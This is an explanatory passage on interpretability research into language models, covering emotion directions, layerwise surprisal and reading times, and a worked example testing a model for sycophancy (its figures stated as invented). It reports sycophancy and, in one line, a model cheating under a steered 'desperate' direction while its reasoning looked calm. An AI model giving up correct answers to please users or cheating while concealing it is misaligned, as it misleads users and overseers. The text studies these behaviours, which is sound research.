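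Other researchers have reproduced parts of this work in open models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) took the main dimension along which emotion directions differ and compared it with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlations reached 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models, against 0.81 for Claude. The correlation with ratings of intensity reached 0.45 when one model had written the stories, but no more than 0.21 when the other had. Neither this study nor *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) tested whether the directions affect behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the resemblance to human ratings very surprising, since a much simpler program that places words by meaning might show it too.

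Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, added a more important control, removing random directions for comparison. In two small Qwen models, a probe that used only eight emotion directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90 percent of the time. But removing those directions lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions, with the activations changed by a similar amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was too small to distinguish from chance. So the models contained plenty of emotional information but seem to have relied only a little on these directions. This doesn't contradict the results for Claude, a far larger model tested on very different tasks.

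### Reading times and middle layers

Studying a model's internals can also reverse the result of a comparison between models and people. People usually take longer to read a word they didn't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Several studies had found that surprisal from large models predicts reading times less well than surprisal from small ones. Some researchers concluded that larger models process language in a less humanlike way.

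Those studies used only the final output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues converted the activations at every layer of 21 open models into word probabilities and compared them with 15 sets of human data. In one set of eye-tracking data, surprisal from fairly early layers improved predictions about five times as much as surprisal from the last fifth of the layers (26.2 against 5.0 on the study's measure). At each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones.

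Luck is an unlikely explanation for the reversal, although a model with 64 layers has more chances to match the data by luck than one with 6. On the datasets where the reversal was clearest, typically around 80 percent of a large model's internal layers beat the best final-layer result from any model in its family. However, larger models still did worse on one dataset from a task in which people choose between two possible next words, and in several languages other than English.

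Researchers had therefore drawn the wrong conclusion about size from the outputs, at least for most of the English data. It is less clear whether the early layers should be called "human-like". Their predictions resemble those of a very simple program that looks only at the previous word. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the early layers match people because people also make limited use of context while reading. That may be right, but the evidence is a correlation, because nobody altered a layer to see whether the match depended on how much context it used.

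### Does the label hold in other settings?

Friedman and Duede argue that matching internal states to everyday psychological categories is "too fragile" without tests of behavior in many settings. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, where accepting means treating it as true for some purpose. A climber may believe that her rope is sound but treat it as unsafe before a dangerous climb. Belief and acceptance both guide action and fit with other things she thinks, so to tell them apart, an observer has to change the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. Her belief should stay the same, but what she accepts may change.

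A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't make this distinction, because its training examples don't vary the stakes. It might not even track truth. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes did better, but they could still be tracking what experts widely believe, since "true" and "widely believed by experts" would apply to nearly all the same training sentences.

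Knowing how a system behaves can also tell researchers what to look for inside it. Friedman and Duede describe electric fish that change their signals to avoid interfering with each other's. Researchers had mapped the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. They realized that prey produce signals covering a small area only after watching the fish hunt. They then tried such signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

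The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more optimistic. They grant that there is less behavioral evidence about language models than about people, but reply that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". Access isn't the same as understanding, as the chip experiments showed, but it allows interventions that psychologists could rarely make. Cronbach and Meehl wanted experiments that changed a trait and checked whether test scores changed too. In their most drastic example, patients did worse on a maze test after brain surgery, though not on conventional verbal tests. Sofroniew and colleagues could undo their intervention on a direction or repeat it at half strength, which the surgeon could not do with the operation.

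This is a strong reply to anyone who doubts that internal states can have a known effect, but it doesn't settle what to call those states. To learn whether a "truth" direction represents belief or acceptance, researchers would have to steer the model with it while varying the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede are right that what to call a state depends on behavior across settings, but their objection is much stronger against a probe used alone than against experiments that combine probes with behavioral tests.

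### Is this model sycophantic?

Suppose a researcher claims that a model is sycophantic, meaning that it gives up correct answers because a user disagrees. She starts with 200 questions that it has answered correctly. When the user objects and suggests a wrong answer, the model switches 80 times, or 40 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The result fits her claim, but the model might be unsure of its answers and give in to any contradiction. To test this, she puts the same objection in a quotation from an anonymous website. The model switches only 24 times, or 12 percent. Much of the effect therefore depends on the objection coming from the user. If the model had switched 80 times again, she should have dropped the word "sycophantic".

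Next she extracts a sycophancy direction from a different kind of conversation, in which users ask for opinions on their poems. She sets the activations along this direction to their average value and repeats the factual questions. The model switches 30 times, or 15 percent. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by the share of the behavior that disappears without it:

1 − 15/40 = 0.625

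A random direction of the same size reduces switching only from 40 to 38 percent, a relative reduction of 1 − 38/40 = 0.05. The sycophancy direction has therefore predicted behavior in a new setting and passed a control.

Another possible explanation is that the direction has a broader effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction, Claude became less sycophantic but also harsher. The researcher should therefore check whether her model still accepts correct objections after the intervention. If it rejects those too, she has found a direction for giving way in general.

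She also asks the model whether it changes its answers to please people, and the reply is no. That denial alone shouldn't change her conclusion, but a self-report that changed when she strengthened the direction would be stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Result that supports the claim | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior: source of the objection | The model gives way mainly to the user | It gives way equally to a website, so it may just be unsure |
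| Behavior: new topics and wording | The difference remains | The difference disappears, so the claim covers only the original questions |
| Internals: suppress the direction | Wrong switches fall much more than with a random direction | They fall equally with both, so this direction doesn't explain the switching |
| Internals: correct objections | The model still accepts them | It rejects them too, so the direction isn't specific to sycophancy |
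| Self-report | The answer changes when the researcher alters the direction | None on its own, since a bare "yes" or "no" may only repeat training |

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the claim. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment. For example, if suppressing the direction changes nothing, the model may still be sycophantic and the poems may have produced a poor direction. The behavioral difference between the user and the website would remain, and the researcher would only have to withdraw her explanation of it.

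Someone with only public access can run behavioral tests and ask the model about itself. In this example, she could conclude that the model gives up correct answers far more readily for a user than for a website, and could warn people not to treat its agreement as confirmation. She could not say which internal state is responsible, and she could not rule one out just because the model's replies sound calm and independent. Claude's reasoning showed no desperation when the "desperate" direction was making it cheat. She could examine an open model for ideas about the cause, but its internals may be organized differently. Van der Ben and colleagues found that directions for pleasant and unpleasant emotions were clearest in the early layers of one model and the later layers of another.
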